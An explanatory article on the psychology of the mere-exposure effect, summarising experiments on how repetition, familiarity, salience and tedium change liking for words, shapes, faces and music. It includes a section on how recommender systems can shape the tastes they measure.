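# How Repetition, Familiarity and Acquired Taste Change What Audiences Like

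## What does it mean for exposure to change an audience's taste?

People tend to like something more after encountering it several times, even if nobody rewards them for it or tells them anything new about it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. Modern research on it began with Robert Zajonc's *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), and psychologists have since tested for it with nonsense words, polygons, paintings and music. Exposure also changes taste in other ways. People tire of what they hear too often, learn the conventions of a style, and sometimes come to love what they first found dull or unpleasant.

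Suppose a listener hears a song on the radio and dislikes it, but a month later she puts it on herself. It may simply have become familiar through repetition. She may have learned the style, so that this song and others like it now make sense to her. Perhaps it was playing throughout a good holiday and she now associates it with the holiday, which would be conditioning. Or friends whose opinion she respects may have kept praising it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and in every case an observer would see only that she now plays a song she used to skip.

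Real cases are usually this muddled. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (2004), mention people who avoid orchestral music but become devoted to Ravel's *Bolero* or Pachelbel's Canon after a popular film has used it. The film exposed them to the music repeatedly, but it also added a story and a mood, and nobody can tell afterwards which of these made them like the music.

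### Liking, recognition, familiarity, quality and choice

An exposure is one encounter with a work, whether or not the person chose it or paid attention, so hearing a song in a supermarket counts. Liking is how favourably a person rates a work or how readily they choose it. Recognition is a person's ability to tell that they have encountered the work before, and it is surprisingly separable from liking.

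Szpunar and colleagues showed that repetition can change liking and recognition separately. They played 50 undergraduates sequences of five to nine piano tones that fit no Western scale, repeating a few of them 64 times. Twenty students heard the sequences quietly in the left ear while they followed a Stephen King story in the right and pressed buttons at every "the" and "and". They gave higher liking ratings to the sequences that had played more often, but their average confidence that they had heard each sequence, on a scale from 1 to 7, ranged only from 3.83 to 4.38, with no reliable differences. The other thirty students had to count the tones. Their confidence rose from 1.72 for new sequences to 6.70 for the most repeated ones, while their liking stayed between 3.72 and 3.85. The difference between the groups in how liking responded to repetition fell just short of statistical significance,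 so the patterns within each group are firmer than the contrast between them.

Familiarity is broader than recognition. It is the sense, or the fact, of having encountered a work or its style before. Vesque, Segobin and colleagues (2026), in *Newly learned items form long-term memory in severe Alzheimer's disease*, graded it on a six-step scale because many of their patients could not answer a yes-or-no question about memory. At step one, the person shows neither recognition nor interest. At step two, the person does not know the piece but finds it pretty, which the researchers label a mere-exposure effect. At step three, the person has an uncertain feeling of having heard it somewhere. At step four, the person recognizes the piece but cannot remember the occasion of hearing it, or remembers it wrongly. Steps five and six add memories of the occasion itself. When people call a song "familiar",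 they usually mean step three or four.

A new song can also be familiar in style. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, played 15 adults 40 instrumental excerpts chosen to be unknown to them and asked, at the first hearing, how far they agreed with "I listen to similar music". Their answers correlated strongly with how much they liked the excerpts. *Atonal Music* (2019), a review of the psychology of atonal music, distinguishes the veridical expectations a listener learns about which note comes next in a particular piece from the schematic expectations she learns about what sort of note tends to come next in a style.

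Familiarity does not guarantee liking. In *Music and Emotions in the Brain* (2011), a brain-imaging study of pop and rock, participants sorted song extracts by familiarity and by liking. Every participant had extracts in all four combinations, including familiar songs they disliked.

Judged quality is how good a person thinks a work is, whether or not she enjoys it. Greenberg and Meskin (2005), two philosophers answering a reader's question, both distinguish enjoyment from merit. Greenberg does so more bluntly, comparing it to the difference between enjoying a food and its being healthy. Meskin says he can judge an opera good when he is too tired to enjoy it, and that he might enjoy a film about the toughest philosopher in the world while thinking little of it. But he adds that enjoying a work is some reason to think it good.

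Ratings support his view. Before their main experiment, Madison and Schiölde had eight professional musicians rate 80 excerpts on separate scales for "I like this music example" and "The music is of high quality". The musicians agreed more about quality than about liking, scoring 0.83 and 0.68 on a standard index of agreement where 1 is the maximum. Explaining the terms can also change the ratings. When Che, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Beauty and Liking*, told half their participants how to understand "beauty" and "liking", beauty ratings of the same 56 images went up and liking ratings went down.

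The remaining measure is choice, or what a person actually picks. Like ratings, it can misrepresent liking. Ward, Goodman and Irwin (2014), in *The same old song*, found that people say they would prefer unfamiliar music and then choose the familiar. Familiarity predicted their choices at least as well as liking did, and being tired of a song even went with choosing it more. Our listener may be playing the song in the second month because it is the one that comes to mind when she opens the app, and a play count would not show that reason.

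### The two-phase experiment

People like what they encounter often, but this is weak evidence that exposure changes taste, because people's tastes also affect what they encounter. Zajonc compared how much Midwestern high-school students liked seven vegetables with how many tons of each American farms produced, and the two rankings correlated at 0.96. But farmers grow a lot of corn partly because people like corn. Zajonc made this point about roses, whose abundance could be either a cause or a result of people liking them. Hit songs raise the same problem, since radio stations play what listeners already enjoy.

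The standard remedy is an experiment in two phases. In the exposure phase, the experimenter presents each item in a set a different number of times, without asking participants for their opinions. In the rating phase, participants rate those items along with new ones from the same pool. The ratings of the new items are the baseline, and any rise above it is the effect of exposure.

In Zajonc's version, 72 people, tested one at a time, learned to pronounce seven-letter nonsense words that he presented as Turkish. He used twelve words, two at each of six frequencies (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25), for a total of 86 trials. Each person then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good. This measures what people guessed a word meant, not how much they liked it, which is partly why Zajonc went on to other tests.

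The design depends on how the experimenter assigns items to frequencies. An earlier team, Johnson, Thomson and Frincke, had shown "jandara" ten times and "mecburi" once to every participant. If people then prefer "jandara", the cause may be the repetition, or "jandara" may just sound nicer. Zajonc rotated the words through the frequencies, so that each word appeared equally often at every frequency, but for different people. Some words sounded better than others regardless of exposure, but each of the twelve received a higher rating from the people who had met it 5, 10 or 25 times than from those who had met it twice or less. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this happening for all twelve words would be about 1 in 4,096, the same as tossing twelve heads in a row.

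Drawing the items at random for each participant has the same effect on average, and Szpunar and colleagues did this for their attentive listeners. A third option is to match groups of items on how much listeners like them at the start. For *Listen, Learn, Like!*, Green, Bærentsen and colleagues (2012) had 49 people who were not in the experiment rate 30 newly composed melodies, then sorted the melodies into five groups whose average liking lay between 2.94 and 2.98 out of 5. Their 21 participants later rated melodies they had heard 0, 2, 8 or 32 times. Unlike matching, random assignment also tends to balance differences that nobody measured.

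Random assignment also controls for praise and holidays. If chance decides which melody plays 32 times, there is no reason to expect that melody to be praised more or associated more with holidays than the others. The early studies of music lacked this protection. Zajonc complained that most took place in classrooms, where the instructor often announced his own preferences beforehand and students gave their opinions aloud in front of each other.

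Comparing ratings of old and new items can hide a increased liking for the style they share. The items normally come from the same style, so if the exposure phase teaches participants that style, their ratings of both should rise, and the comparison cancels out the gain. To detect it, an experimenter needs some new items that follow the learned rules and others that break them. When people prefer the items that follow the rules, researchers call this a structural exposure effect.

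The timing of the ratings also matters. A rating before the exposure phase is itself an exposure, which is why Zajonc left it out. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that timing may explain part of a disagreement in the literature, because researchers collect ratings after the exposures in studies of mere exposure but at every repetition in studies of aesthetic fatigue. The paper's 40 participants judged 40 photographs "beautiful" or "not beautiful" twice. The second viewing made no detectable difference, but a single repeat is a weak test.

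### How large is an effect?

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as *d* or *r*. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If exposed songs average 5.5, unexposed songs average 5, and ratings typically differ from their average by one point, *d* is 0.5. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an exposed song would be higher than one of an unexposed song about 64 times in 100, and lower the other 36.

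When each person rates everything, researchers often divide by the spread of the individual differences instead, and the two versions of *d* are not interchangeable. Calculated the second way, the gap between 32 hearings and none in the experiment by Green and colleagues is about 0.5.

The other measure, *r*, is a correlation, which shows how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two have in common. In Madison and Schiölde's data, the correlation between liking and familiarity with similar music was 0.61, so a little over a third of the variation was shared. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.5 converts to an *r* of 0.24, close to the 0.26 that Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis gave for mere exposure.

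### When the experimenter is an optimizer

In laboratory studies, researchers set and record the number of exposures. Outside the laboratory, that number increasingly depends on an optimizer, a system that adjusts its outputs or choices to raise a measured reward. The usual example is a recommender system, the software that decides which songs or films to offer each user. Its reward is often an audience-response reward, a signal based on audience behavior such as ratings, plays, purchases or time spent.

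Now write the listener's rating of a song as

R = L + g(n) + e

where L is how much she would like the song if the system had never shown it to her before, n is the number of times it already has, g(n) is the change in liking that those showings caused, and e is noise. For two songs A and B the expected difference in rating is (L_A − L_B) + (g(n_A) − g(n_B)). The experimenter wants the second bracket, and gets it by assigning songs at random so that the first one averages out to zero. A recommender that is trying to learn her taste wants the first bracket. It has no such luck with the second, because it has been showing more of whatever she rated well. A later rating therefore partly measures what the system has already shown. Suppose she would have given both songs 5 out of 10, and eight plays lift song A to 6. The data now favour song A, the system plays it again, and some of its success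 in "finding" her taste is its own doing.

Ratings are imperfect evidence of what people like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings, lists three known problems: people rate what they chose to watch, the same person rates the same item differently on different days, and seeing a predicted rating shifts a person's own rating towards it. Recommender systems also have considerable room to influence users, who tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random, according to *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025).

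Direct evidence that a recommender shifts taste through exposure is harder to find. *SimUSER* (2025) used a language model to simulate 50 users scrolling through a service that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, the simulated users tended to rate those two categories higher. But no real person's taste changed, and a language model trained on a great deal of human writing about taste could produce that pattern even if no person behaved that way.

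Measuring a shift in taste requires knowing what the person would have liked without the exposure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under some baseline policy, and acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. In the two-phase experiment, the items shown zero times provide the baseline. A streaming service could create one by withholding some songs from randomly chosen listeners.

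### Showing a work again and making another like it

Controlling how often people encounter a work is different from controlling what gets made. *Neural Correlates of Familiarity in Music Listening* (2018) notes that musical repetition occurs within a piece, across pieces and across hearings. A radio station controls repetition across hearings, since it can play a song forty times a week but cannot rewrite the chorus. A songwriter or a music-generating model controls how often the chorus returns and how much the next song shares with the last, but may have no say in whether anyone hears either song twice. What many works have in common, such as a chord pattern, a plot shape or a visual style, is called a formula.

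A listener who hears one song forty times learns that song, but if she hears forty songs built on the same chord pattern, she learns the pattern, and any liking this produces can extend to songs that haven't been written yet. A recommender with a large catalogue is somewhere between the station and the songwriter, because it can expose her to a formula by selecting songs that use it, without writing any or ever repeating a title.

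A simple comparison can't show how much each kind of control matters. Madison and Schiölde used both kinds of familiarity to predict liking ratings for their 40 excerpts, and initial familiarity with similar music carried somewhat more weight (0.55 on a standardised scale) than the number of hearings (0.46). But while the experimenters set the number of hearings, the listeners' familiarity with the style came from years of playing music they had presumably picked because they liked it, so their liking may have led to the familiarity rather than the other way round.

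## Does repetition alone make people like something more, and why?

The idea that repetition increases liking is older than the experiments that test it. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, discussed it in his 1876 book on aesthetics, and in 1910 Edward Titchener described a glow of warmth that comes with recognizing something familiar. He thought people like an old tune because they recognize it. Much of the research since then has been about whether liking depends on recognition in this way.

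### Words, characters and faces

Zajonc pointed out a weakness in his own experiment with invented Turkish words. Participants said each word aloud every time they saw it, so they had also practised pronouncing the words they saw 25 times. When 22 other students rated how easy the words were to say, the easier words tended to be those for which participants had guessed more positive meanings (*r* = 0.46). Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants could neither read nor pronounce. They only looked at each character, for about two seconds at a time.

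In a third experiment, Zajonc asked about liking itself. He showed University of Michigan students yearbook photographs of men graduating from Michigan State, telling them the study was about visual memory, and asked how much they might like each man. The results below use a scale from 0 (worst) to 6 (best), with 3 as neutral.

| What people saw | Average rating with no exposure | Average rating after 25 exposures | Items that showed the effect |
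| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented Turkish words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Men's faces | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

After 50 seconds of looking at each item, people's ratings moved about one point, from slightly on the bad side of neutral to slightly on the good side. Results were least regular for faces, perhaps because people already have opinions about them.

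Most of the gain came early. The ratings followed a roughly straight line when Zajonc plotted them against the logarithm of the number of exposures, or

rating = a + b log(n)

where n is the number of exposures and a and b are constants. On this formula, going from 1 exposure to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100, although Zajonc never went beyond 25.

Zajonc used the formula to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words to people. He replied that a reader may already have met a common word a thousand times. Ten more exposures would then add b log(1010/1000), which is about 230 times smaller than the gain from 1 exposure to 10 and too small for an experiment of this size to detect. This is a fair reply, but it also means that a failure to find an effect with familiar material can never count against the hypothesis.

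Zajonc also described an earlier experiment that measured choice. Becknell, Wilson and Baird showed women slides of nonsense syllables 1, 4, 7 or 10 times and then offered them pairs of boxes of nylon stockings with the syllables printed on them as brand names. The women tended to choose the brand they had seen more often.

### Liking without recognition

If Titchener was right, the effect should disappear when people cannot recognize what they have seen. In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) tried to make recognition impossible. They showed each of 24 participants ten irregular black octagons, five times each, for one millisecond each time, through filters that dimmed the light. They chose these conditions because people in preliminary studies had recognized shapes shown this way no better than chance.

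Each participant then saw ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new, with each pair shown for one second. They chose which octagon in each pair they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. Half answered the liking question for all the pairs first, and half answered the recognition question first. Participants chose the old octagon 48% of the time when asked which they had seen, and 60% of the time when asked which they liked. Sixteen of the 24 preferred the old shapes overall, while only five recognized them at better than chance. If both counts mean people who chose the old octagon in at least six of the ten pairs, random guessing would produce about nine on either question.

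Participants favored the old octagon only when they had some confidence in their preference. They chose it 63% of the time when they were half-sure and 60% when they were sure, but 48% when they said they were guessing. Confidence made no such difference to how well they recognized the old octagon.

Later researchers have doubted that the participants were unaware of the shapes. A score of 48% on 240 choices has a margin of error of about six points, so it doesn't rule out slight recognition. The test was also demanding. Someone who glimpsed one corner of an octagon might not be able to tell which of two shapes it belonged to, even if the glimpse affected which one looked nicer. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite four papers from 2003 to 2013 as evidence that the effect may be smaller, or absent, when people are unaware of the exposures.

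In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues re-examined three papers on subliminal exposure that had used indirect measures of liking. For each reported effect, they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. One was 28, but the rest were below 3, which by the usual convention is only anecdotal evidence.

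Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, noted that in Bornstein's earlier meta-analysis, repetition increased liking substantially more when people perceived the items without awareness than when they perceived them consciously. They compared exposures of 5 and 500 milliseconds and found a larger effect for the shorter ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether exposure works without awareness. The evidence that liking can rise without recognition is stronger, because it doesn't depend on one-millisecond flashes. Szpunar and colleagues distracted people with a story while playing tone sequences that they could hear well. The listeners came to like the frequent sequences more, without becoming any surer that they had heard them.

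Recognition does not prevent the effect either. In the melody experiment by Green and colleagues, people became more certain they had heard a melody with each increase in hearings from 0 to 32, and they still liked the melodies they had heard 32 times best. However, the liking result only just reached statistical significance, and the only significant pairwise comparison was between 32 hearings and none.

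### The average effect and the missing failures

Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking (a *d* of about 0.54). The effect varied widely between procedures. It was larger when the exposures were brief and when people waited before giving their ratings. It was weaker in children, and weaker for drawings and paintings than for most other materials. The most puzzling result was that experiments that mixed many items in one session produced a moderate effect, while those that showed a single item over and over produced no significant effect.

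Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, used 268 curves from 81 articles to estimate how ratings changed with the number of exposures, rather than averaging one number per experiment. Overall, ratings rose with repeated exposure but fell at high numbers of exposures. The curve had this shape for every kind of visual material but not for sounds. It appeared with exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute, and in studies that collected the ratings after all the exposures. It also appeared in both mixed and single-item sessions, which fits poorly with Bornstein's result. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing model of the effect adequately explains the findings.

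A meta-analysis will overestimate the effect of repetition on liking if failed experiments go unpublished and are left out. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, listed five papers from 1985 to 2009 that reported failures, and suggested that there might be more that were never published. More failures have been reported since. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an experiment in which younger and older adults judged the gender of 24 faces that appeared different numbers of times. Five to ten minutes later, they saw those faces and 24 new ones and rated how much they would like each person. The researchers followed procedures that had worked before, but found substantial evidence that repetition did not affect liking. An experiment with Chinese characters that Smith ran in 2025 was inconclusive.

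Studies with large samples also find smaller effects. Van Dessel and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments and preregistered the third. In the first two, people saw the nonsense words "Fevkani" and "Lokanta", one more often than the other. They liked the more frequent word better by an average of 0.13 points on a nine-point scale. In the third, which used invented food brands that appeared 0, 2 or 12 times, the average difference was 0.09. Both differences were statistically reliable but too small for people to notice in themselves.

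These studies may understate the effect. No item appeared more than 12 times in the exposure phase, and many participants rated the items only after an indirect test had shown them all many more times. Mrkva and Van Boven stayed closer to the classic procedure, showing 100 American adults Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting online. On a scale from −3 to 3, items that had never appeared averaged −0.28, items that had appeared three times 0.05, and items that had appeared nine times 0.30. The difference between nine exposures and none corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, or an *r* of about 0.19. Repetition evidently can raise liking, but Bornstein's 0.26 is probably closer to the effect under a favorable procedure than to the effect of repetition in general.

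### Does exposure wear away a fear of the new?

Zajonc's own explanation was that animals benefit from being wary of new things, which may be dangerous. If nothing bad happens, the animal should be less wary the next time, and its attitude to the object should improve without any reward. He quoted the ethologist Konrad Lorenz on young ravens, which flee from a new object, stare at it for hours from a high perch, and then approach very gradually. He also mentioned a student who attended a speech class at Oregon State University inside a large black bag. According to the professor, the other students' hostility turned to curiosity and then to friendship.

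If this account is right, unfamiliar things should cause arousal that fades with exposure. Zajonc tested this by showing nonsense words to 15 people, and had usable data from 14. He measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal because people sweat slightly. The response to a word shrank over the first seven or eight exposures and then levelled off. General tiredness cannot explain the decline, because a word shown only once, on the 67th of 86 trials, still produced a strong response.

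People and animals often turn towards new things, but this doesn't show that they are attracted to them rather than afraid, because they may look at something without liking it. Albert Harrison, whose doctoral thesis Zajonc drew on, measured how much one group of people explored a set of items and how much another group liked them. The correlations were between −0.60 and −0.69, so the items that the first group explored more tended to be liked less by the second.

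Losing wariness seems unlikely to be what makes someone prefer one nonsense word to another, because the items in these experiments are hardly frightening. Mrkva and Van Boven asked participants how uneasy each item made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.00 for items they had never seen and 1.77 for items they had seen nine times. The drop was reliable, but it was small and started from a low level. Losing a fear also doesn't explain why ratings rise past neutral to positive. And if exposure worked by removing a negative reaction, the things people dislike at first should gain the most, but reviews of the literature find larger gains for neutral and pleasant things. Wariness may still matter for music or art that people find threatening or very strange.

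### Fluency

Repetition makes things easier to perceive and process, and psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Two theories describe how fluency could produce liking. In the hedonic version, ease is pleasant in itself, so whatever becomes easier to process becomes more likable. In the misattribution version, which Bornstein and D'Agostino developed, ease is neutral. A person notices that a shape is easy to take in but doesn't know why. When asked whether she likes it, she takes the ease as a sign that she does.

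The two versions differ on how recognizing something affects liking. According to the misattribution theory, people who know they have seen something before have the correct explanation for why it is easy to process, so they should stop mistaking that ease for liking. The effect should therefore be strongest when recognition is weakest, which is what Bornstein's meta-analysis found. The theory also predicts that fluency will affect whatever judgment the experimenter asks for. Other experiments have found that repetition also raises ratings of a stimulus's brightness or truth, which a theory about fear would not predict.

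Some results are consistent with either version. Green and colleagues' participants took about 0.15 seconds less to rate the melodies they had heard 32 times than to rate the others. In Mrkva and Van Boven's experiment, ratings of how easy an item was to process rose from 3.80 out of 7 with no exposures to 4.33 with nine.

But the misattribution theory is hard to reconcile with results from people who remember well. Green and colleagues' listeners knew which melodies they had heard and still liked them more. Kirby lists several studies in which telling people to memorize items made them like the items more, although better memory should have made it easier for them to attribute their reaction to repetition.

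Van Dessel and colleagues raise another difficulty for the theory. Some versions of it hold that liking changes only when someone asks for a rating, because that is when the misattribution happens. They used an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two keys and are usually faster when a word they like shares a key with pleasant words. The test detected a preference for the word people had seen more often, even when they took it before anyone had asked what they liked. The preference also persisted even though the test showed both words dozens of times, which should have made them about equally easy to process.

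Hedonic fluency explains these results better because it doesn't require ignorance or a rating. Its weak point is an experiment by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in which repeated exposure also raised liking for some new items that did not look similar to the old ones. Practice with one shape should not make a quite different shape easier to see. It might put people in a better mood, but that would be a different explanation.

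### Do people infer that frequent things are good?

Perhaps people notice that something keeps turning up and infer that it is probably safe, because it has done no harm, or probably decent, because everyone uses it. This inference could be quick and barely conscious, but it requires some idea of how often the thing appeared.

The theory predicts that telling people how often something will appear should affect how much they like it, even before they see it. Van Dessel and colleagues had tested this in 2017 by telling people how many times they would see various items, then measuring their reactions before showing them any. The instructions changed how people evaluated the items on indirect tests. No other explanation in this section predicts this result as directly, because people who haven't seen the items have had no chance to become less afraid of them or better at perceiving them.

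In the website experiments, people reliably rated the more frequent item higher only if they correctly remembered which one it was. In the first two, these people liked it better by 0.19 points out of nine. People who thought both words had appeared equally often, or who mixed up which was more frequent, showed no reliable preference.

This is weaker support than it looks. The researchers asked about frequency at the very end, so someone who liked "Lokanta" might have concluded that she had seen it more often. People who paid attention would also remember more and react more strongly to the words, without inferring anything. When the researchers pooled the indirect tests, the effect was about as large in people who thought the frequencies were equal as in those who remembered correctly.

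The theory also has to explain why Szpunar and colleagues' distracted listeners preferred the sequences they had heard often, since they couldn't tell which ones those were and so had little to infer from. Inference may add to the effect when people know how often they have heard something, but if that result holds up, it probably can't explain all of the effect.

### Salience and the mixed session

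Mrkva and Van Boven try to explain why the effect of exposure in Bornstein's data depends on what else is in the session. If exposure works by reducing fear or increasing fluency, nine exposures should have the same effect regardless of the other items. They propose that people like an item more when it stands out from those around it, which they call salience, and that appearing more often than the others makes it stand out.

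When people see only one item repeatedly, it has nothing to stand out from, or it stands out equally after one exposure and after twenty, so their liking for it should not change much. In a mixed session, the frequent items stand out more than the rarer ones. This explains why mixing frequencies produces larger effects, which neither wariness nor fluency explains in any simple way.

To test whether repetition alone makes people like something more, an experimenter has to separate the number of times an item appears from how frequent it is relative to other items. Mrkva and Van Boven did this by showing one group items 9, 3 or 1 times and another group items 9, 18 or 27 times. With equal numbers of items at each level, the items shown nine times make up 69% of what the first group sees and 17% of what the second group sees. If only the absolute number mattered, both groups should like these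 items equally. The first group, for whom they were the most frequent items, liked them more, and the absolute number had no significant effect.

Older experiments with Chinese characters show a similar pattern. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated characters they had seen nine times at 0.77 when the other characters had appeared three times, 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others had appeared 243 times. Mrkva and Van Boven warn that these ratings come from different experiments. A session that shows anything 243 times is also likely to be very dull, and boredom could lower every rating in it.

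The researchers also tested salience without changing the number of exposures, by showing one item in dark gray among light gray ones, or the reverse. This raised people's liking for the item, which is the best evidence that salience causes liking. In their first experiment, exposure raised liking by an estimated 0.10 points through salience, compared with 0.03 each through fluency and unease. This statistical evidence is weaker because participants reported how much each item had stood out after seeing the whole set, and they may have remembered the ones they liked as standing out.

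Besides raising liking, salience makes judgments more extreme in both directions, which the other explanations do not predict. Both effects raise ratings of things people already like, but for things they dislike, the second effect works against the first. This would explain why exposure does less for unpleasant things, which the wariness account does not explain well.

Montoya and colleagues found the same curve in single-item sessions as in mixed ones, which is a problem for the theory. An item can also stand out without being frequent. One new song in a playlist of old favorites stands out because it is new, so under the theory the new song would have the advantage.

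### Rehearsal

The remaining explanation is mental repetition. A catchy tune that someone has heard three times may have gone through her mind fifty times since, and those repetitions may also affect how much she likes it. If so, people who hear two tunes equally often but mentally rehearse only one should like them differently.

Kirby tested this with letters of the alphabet. In her first full experiment, 352 students had to keep four letters in mind while those four and four others appeared on a screen, nine times each. Half the students pressed the space bar for the letters they were remembering, and half pressed it for the others, so that pressing a key could not explain the result. Afterwards they preferred the letters they had rehearsed. The effect size (*d*) was 0.84 on an Implicit Association Test and 0.34 when they chose the more attractive of two letters. With abstract images, which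 have no names to repeat silently, the figures were 1.07 and 0.91.

These effects are much larger than the usual ones for exposure, even though both sets of items appeared equally often. But Kirby compared rehearsed letters only with unrehearsed ones, not with letters that were never shown, so the gap could come partly from a fall in liking for the letters that students had to dismiss. The rehearsed letters were also the ones that mattered for the task, and people may like whatever they are looking for.

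Craver-Lemley and Bornstein (2006), in *Self-generated visual imagery alters the mere exposure effect*, avoided the second problem by using a single picture. They repeatedly showed 79 students the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, telling half to see a duck and half to see a rabbit. The students later rated two altered versions, one clearly a duck and the other clearly a rabbit, and gave the higher rating to the one they had been imagining. Everyone had looked at the same lines, so the difference must have come from what they imagined. But it could also be ordinary familiarity, because a student who has imagined a duck many times finds a duck easier to see.

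The idea that mental rehearsal makes people like repeated things doesn't fit well with the results of Szpunar and colleagues. Liking rose among students who were busy with a story and had little chance to go over the tones mentally, but hardly changed among those who counted the tones. An octagon shown for one millisecond leaves even less to rehearse. However, counting tones isn't the same as humming them, so the result for the students who counted is weaker evidence against rehearsal than it seems.

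No single explanation covers all the results, but different explanations could account for different ones. Fluency can operate when people barely notice a stimulus, while salience and inference require them to notice differences between stimuli, and rehearsal requires them to make some effort. Changing an experiment's instructions may therefore change which mechanism operates, which would help explain why the size of the effect varies so much.

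### Absolute frequency, relative frequency and knowing about it

Suppose a radio station plays a new single forty times a week and every other song five times. If repetition works through fluency or reduced wariness, the forty plays should help the single no matter how often the station plays other songs. If repetition works through salience, the single benefits from being played more often than the others, and it would lose that advantage if the station played every song forty times. In that case, record companies that all bought heavy airplay would mostly cancel out each other's gains.

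The laboratory evidence favors relative frequency when people compare items from one short session. Outside the laboratory, it is less clear whether listeners compare a song with others on the same station, everything they heard that week, or only songs in the same style. Absolute frequency may also matter more for a work strange enough to put people off, since listeners have to get used to it before it can benefit from standing out. Under Zajonc's logarithmic formula, both kinds of campaign should do much more for an unknown song than for one everybody has heard hundreds of times.

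Repetition seems to increase liking even when people know they have encountered the thing before, as Green and colleagues' listeners did. In Van Dessel and colleagues' experiments, only the people who remembered the exposure frequencies correctly showed a reliable preference. The results of Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment stayed significant after they removed the four participants who had guessed its purpose.

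Repetition may have less effect on people who know it is the reason they like something. Most of these experiments hid their purpose, so participants had no reason to correct for repetition. The misattribution theory predicts that a listener who credits a song's appeal to heavy airplay will like it less. The inference theory predicts the same if she learns that somebody paid for the airplay, because frequency is then no evidence of how good or popular the song is. Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that people may already correct for repetition in this way when asked directly what they like, because they don't consider frequency a good enough reason for liking something. Repetition did affect direct ratings less than the indirect tests, but the difference was very small and the evidence for it was weak.

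## When does further repetition reduce liking?

Most people have at some point stopped enjoying a song because they heard it too often. The usual explanations for why repetition increases liking suggest that the gains should shrink, but most don't explain why liking would fall. Psychologists call this fall satiation or tedium, and usually attribute it to boredom.

### The Wundt curve and Berlyne's theory

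In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described how a sensation becomes more pleasant as it gets stronger and then, past some point, less pleasant. Salt, for example, improves soup until there is too much of it. On a graph, this relationship between strength and pleasantness forms an inverted U, which psychologists call the Wundt curve.

Daniel Berlyne applied the curve to art around 1970. He replaced the strength of a sensation with what he called arousal potential, roughly how much a work excites or challenges the person who encounters it. New, complex and surprising works have a lot of it. Berlyne thought people like a moderate amount best, because works with too little are boring and works with too much are confusing or even threatening.

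Repetition makes a work less new, so it moves the listener along the Wundt curve from right to left. A song may be too strange for her at first, then just right, and finally trivial. If the song is simple and conventional, she may start at the peak and like it less with every further hearing.

In Berlyne's two-factor theory, repetition affects liking through two processes at once. The listener learns that the work is harmless, which raises her liking, much as in Zajonc's account of wariness. She also gets bored, which lowers it. Most of the learning happens in the early hearings, while boredom keeps building. Her liking therefore rises at first, then falls once boredom lowers it more than further learning raises it.

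The theory implies that liking should peak early for simple works and attentive listeners, and much later, if at all, for complex works that people hear in the background (Schellenberg, Peretz and Vieillard, 2008, *Liking for happy- and sad-sounding music*).

These predictions are hard to test rigorously because arousal potential is hard to measure. It depends partly on complexity, which Madison and Schiölde call notoriously difficult to define for music. If liking peaks sooner than expected, a defender of the theory can say the piece was simpler than it seemed.

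### A worked example

An invented formula shows how the two processes can produce a peak:

L(n) = 3(1 − e^(−0.3n)) − 0.1n

L(n) is the change in a listener's liking for a song after n hearings, in points on a rating scale. The first term is the benefit of getting to know the song, which grows quickly and then levels off near 3 points. The second term is tedium, which lowers liking by a tenth of a point per hearing. All the numbers are made up.

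| Hearings | Benefit of familiarity | Tedium | Change in liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.93 |
| 16 | 2.98 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| 32 | 3.00 | 3.20 | −0.20 |

A listener's liking for a song peaks when one more hearing would add as much tedium as benefit. If the benefit of another hearing after n hearings is 0.9e^(−0.3n) and the tedium it adds is always 0.1, the peak comes at n = ln 9 / 0.3, or a little over 7 hearings. Liking returns to its starting level after about 30. Between those two points, each hearing reduces liking, but the listener still likes the song more than at the start.

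If she bores half as easily, making the tedium term 0.05n, the peak moves only to about 10 hearings, but the return to the starting point moves to about 60. An experiment that tests whether people like an overplayed song less than a new one is therefore testing for something that happens long after the peak. To find the peak, the experimenter has to test several numbers of hearings, including some in the middle.

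### Why two reviews reached different answers

Montoya and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis found an inverted-U for visual material but not for sounds. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) reviewed 57 studies from the previous 115 years. They judged 50 compatible with an inverted-U, five mixed and two completely incompatible.

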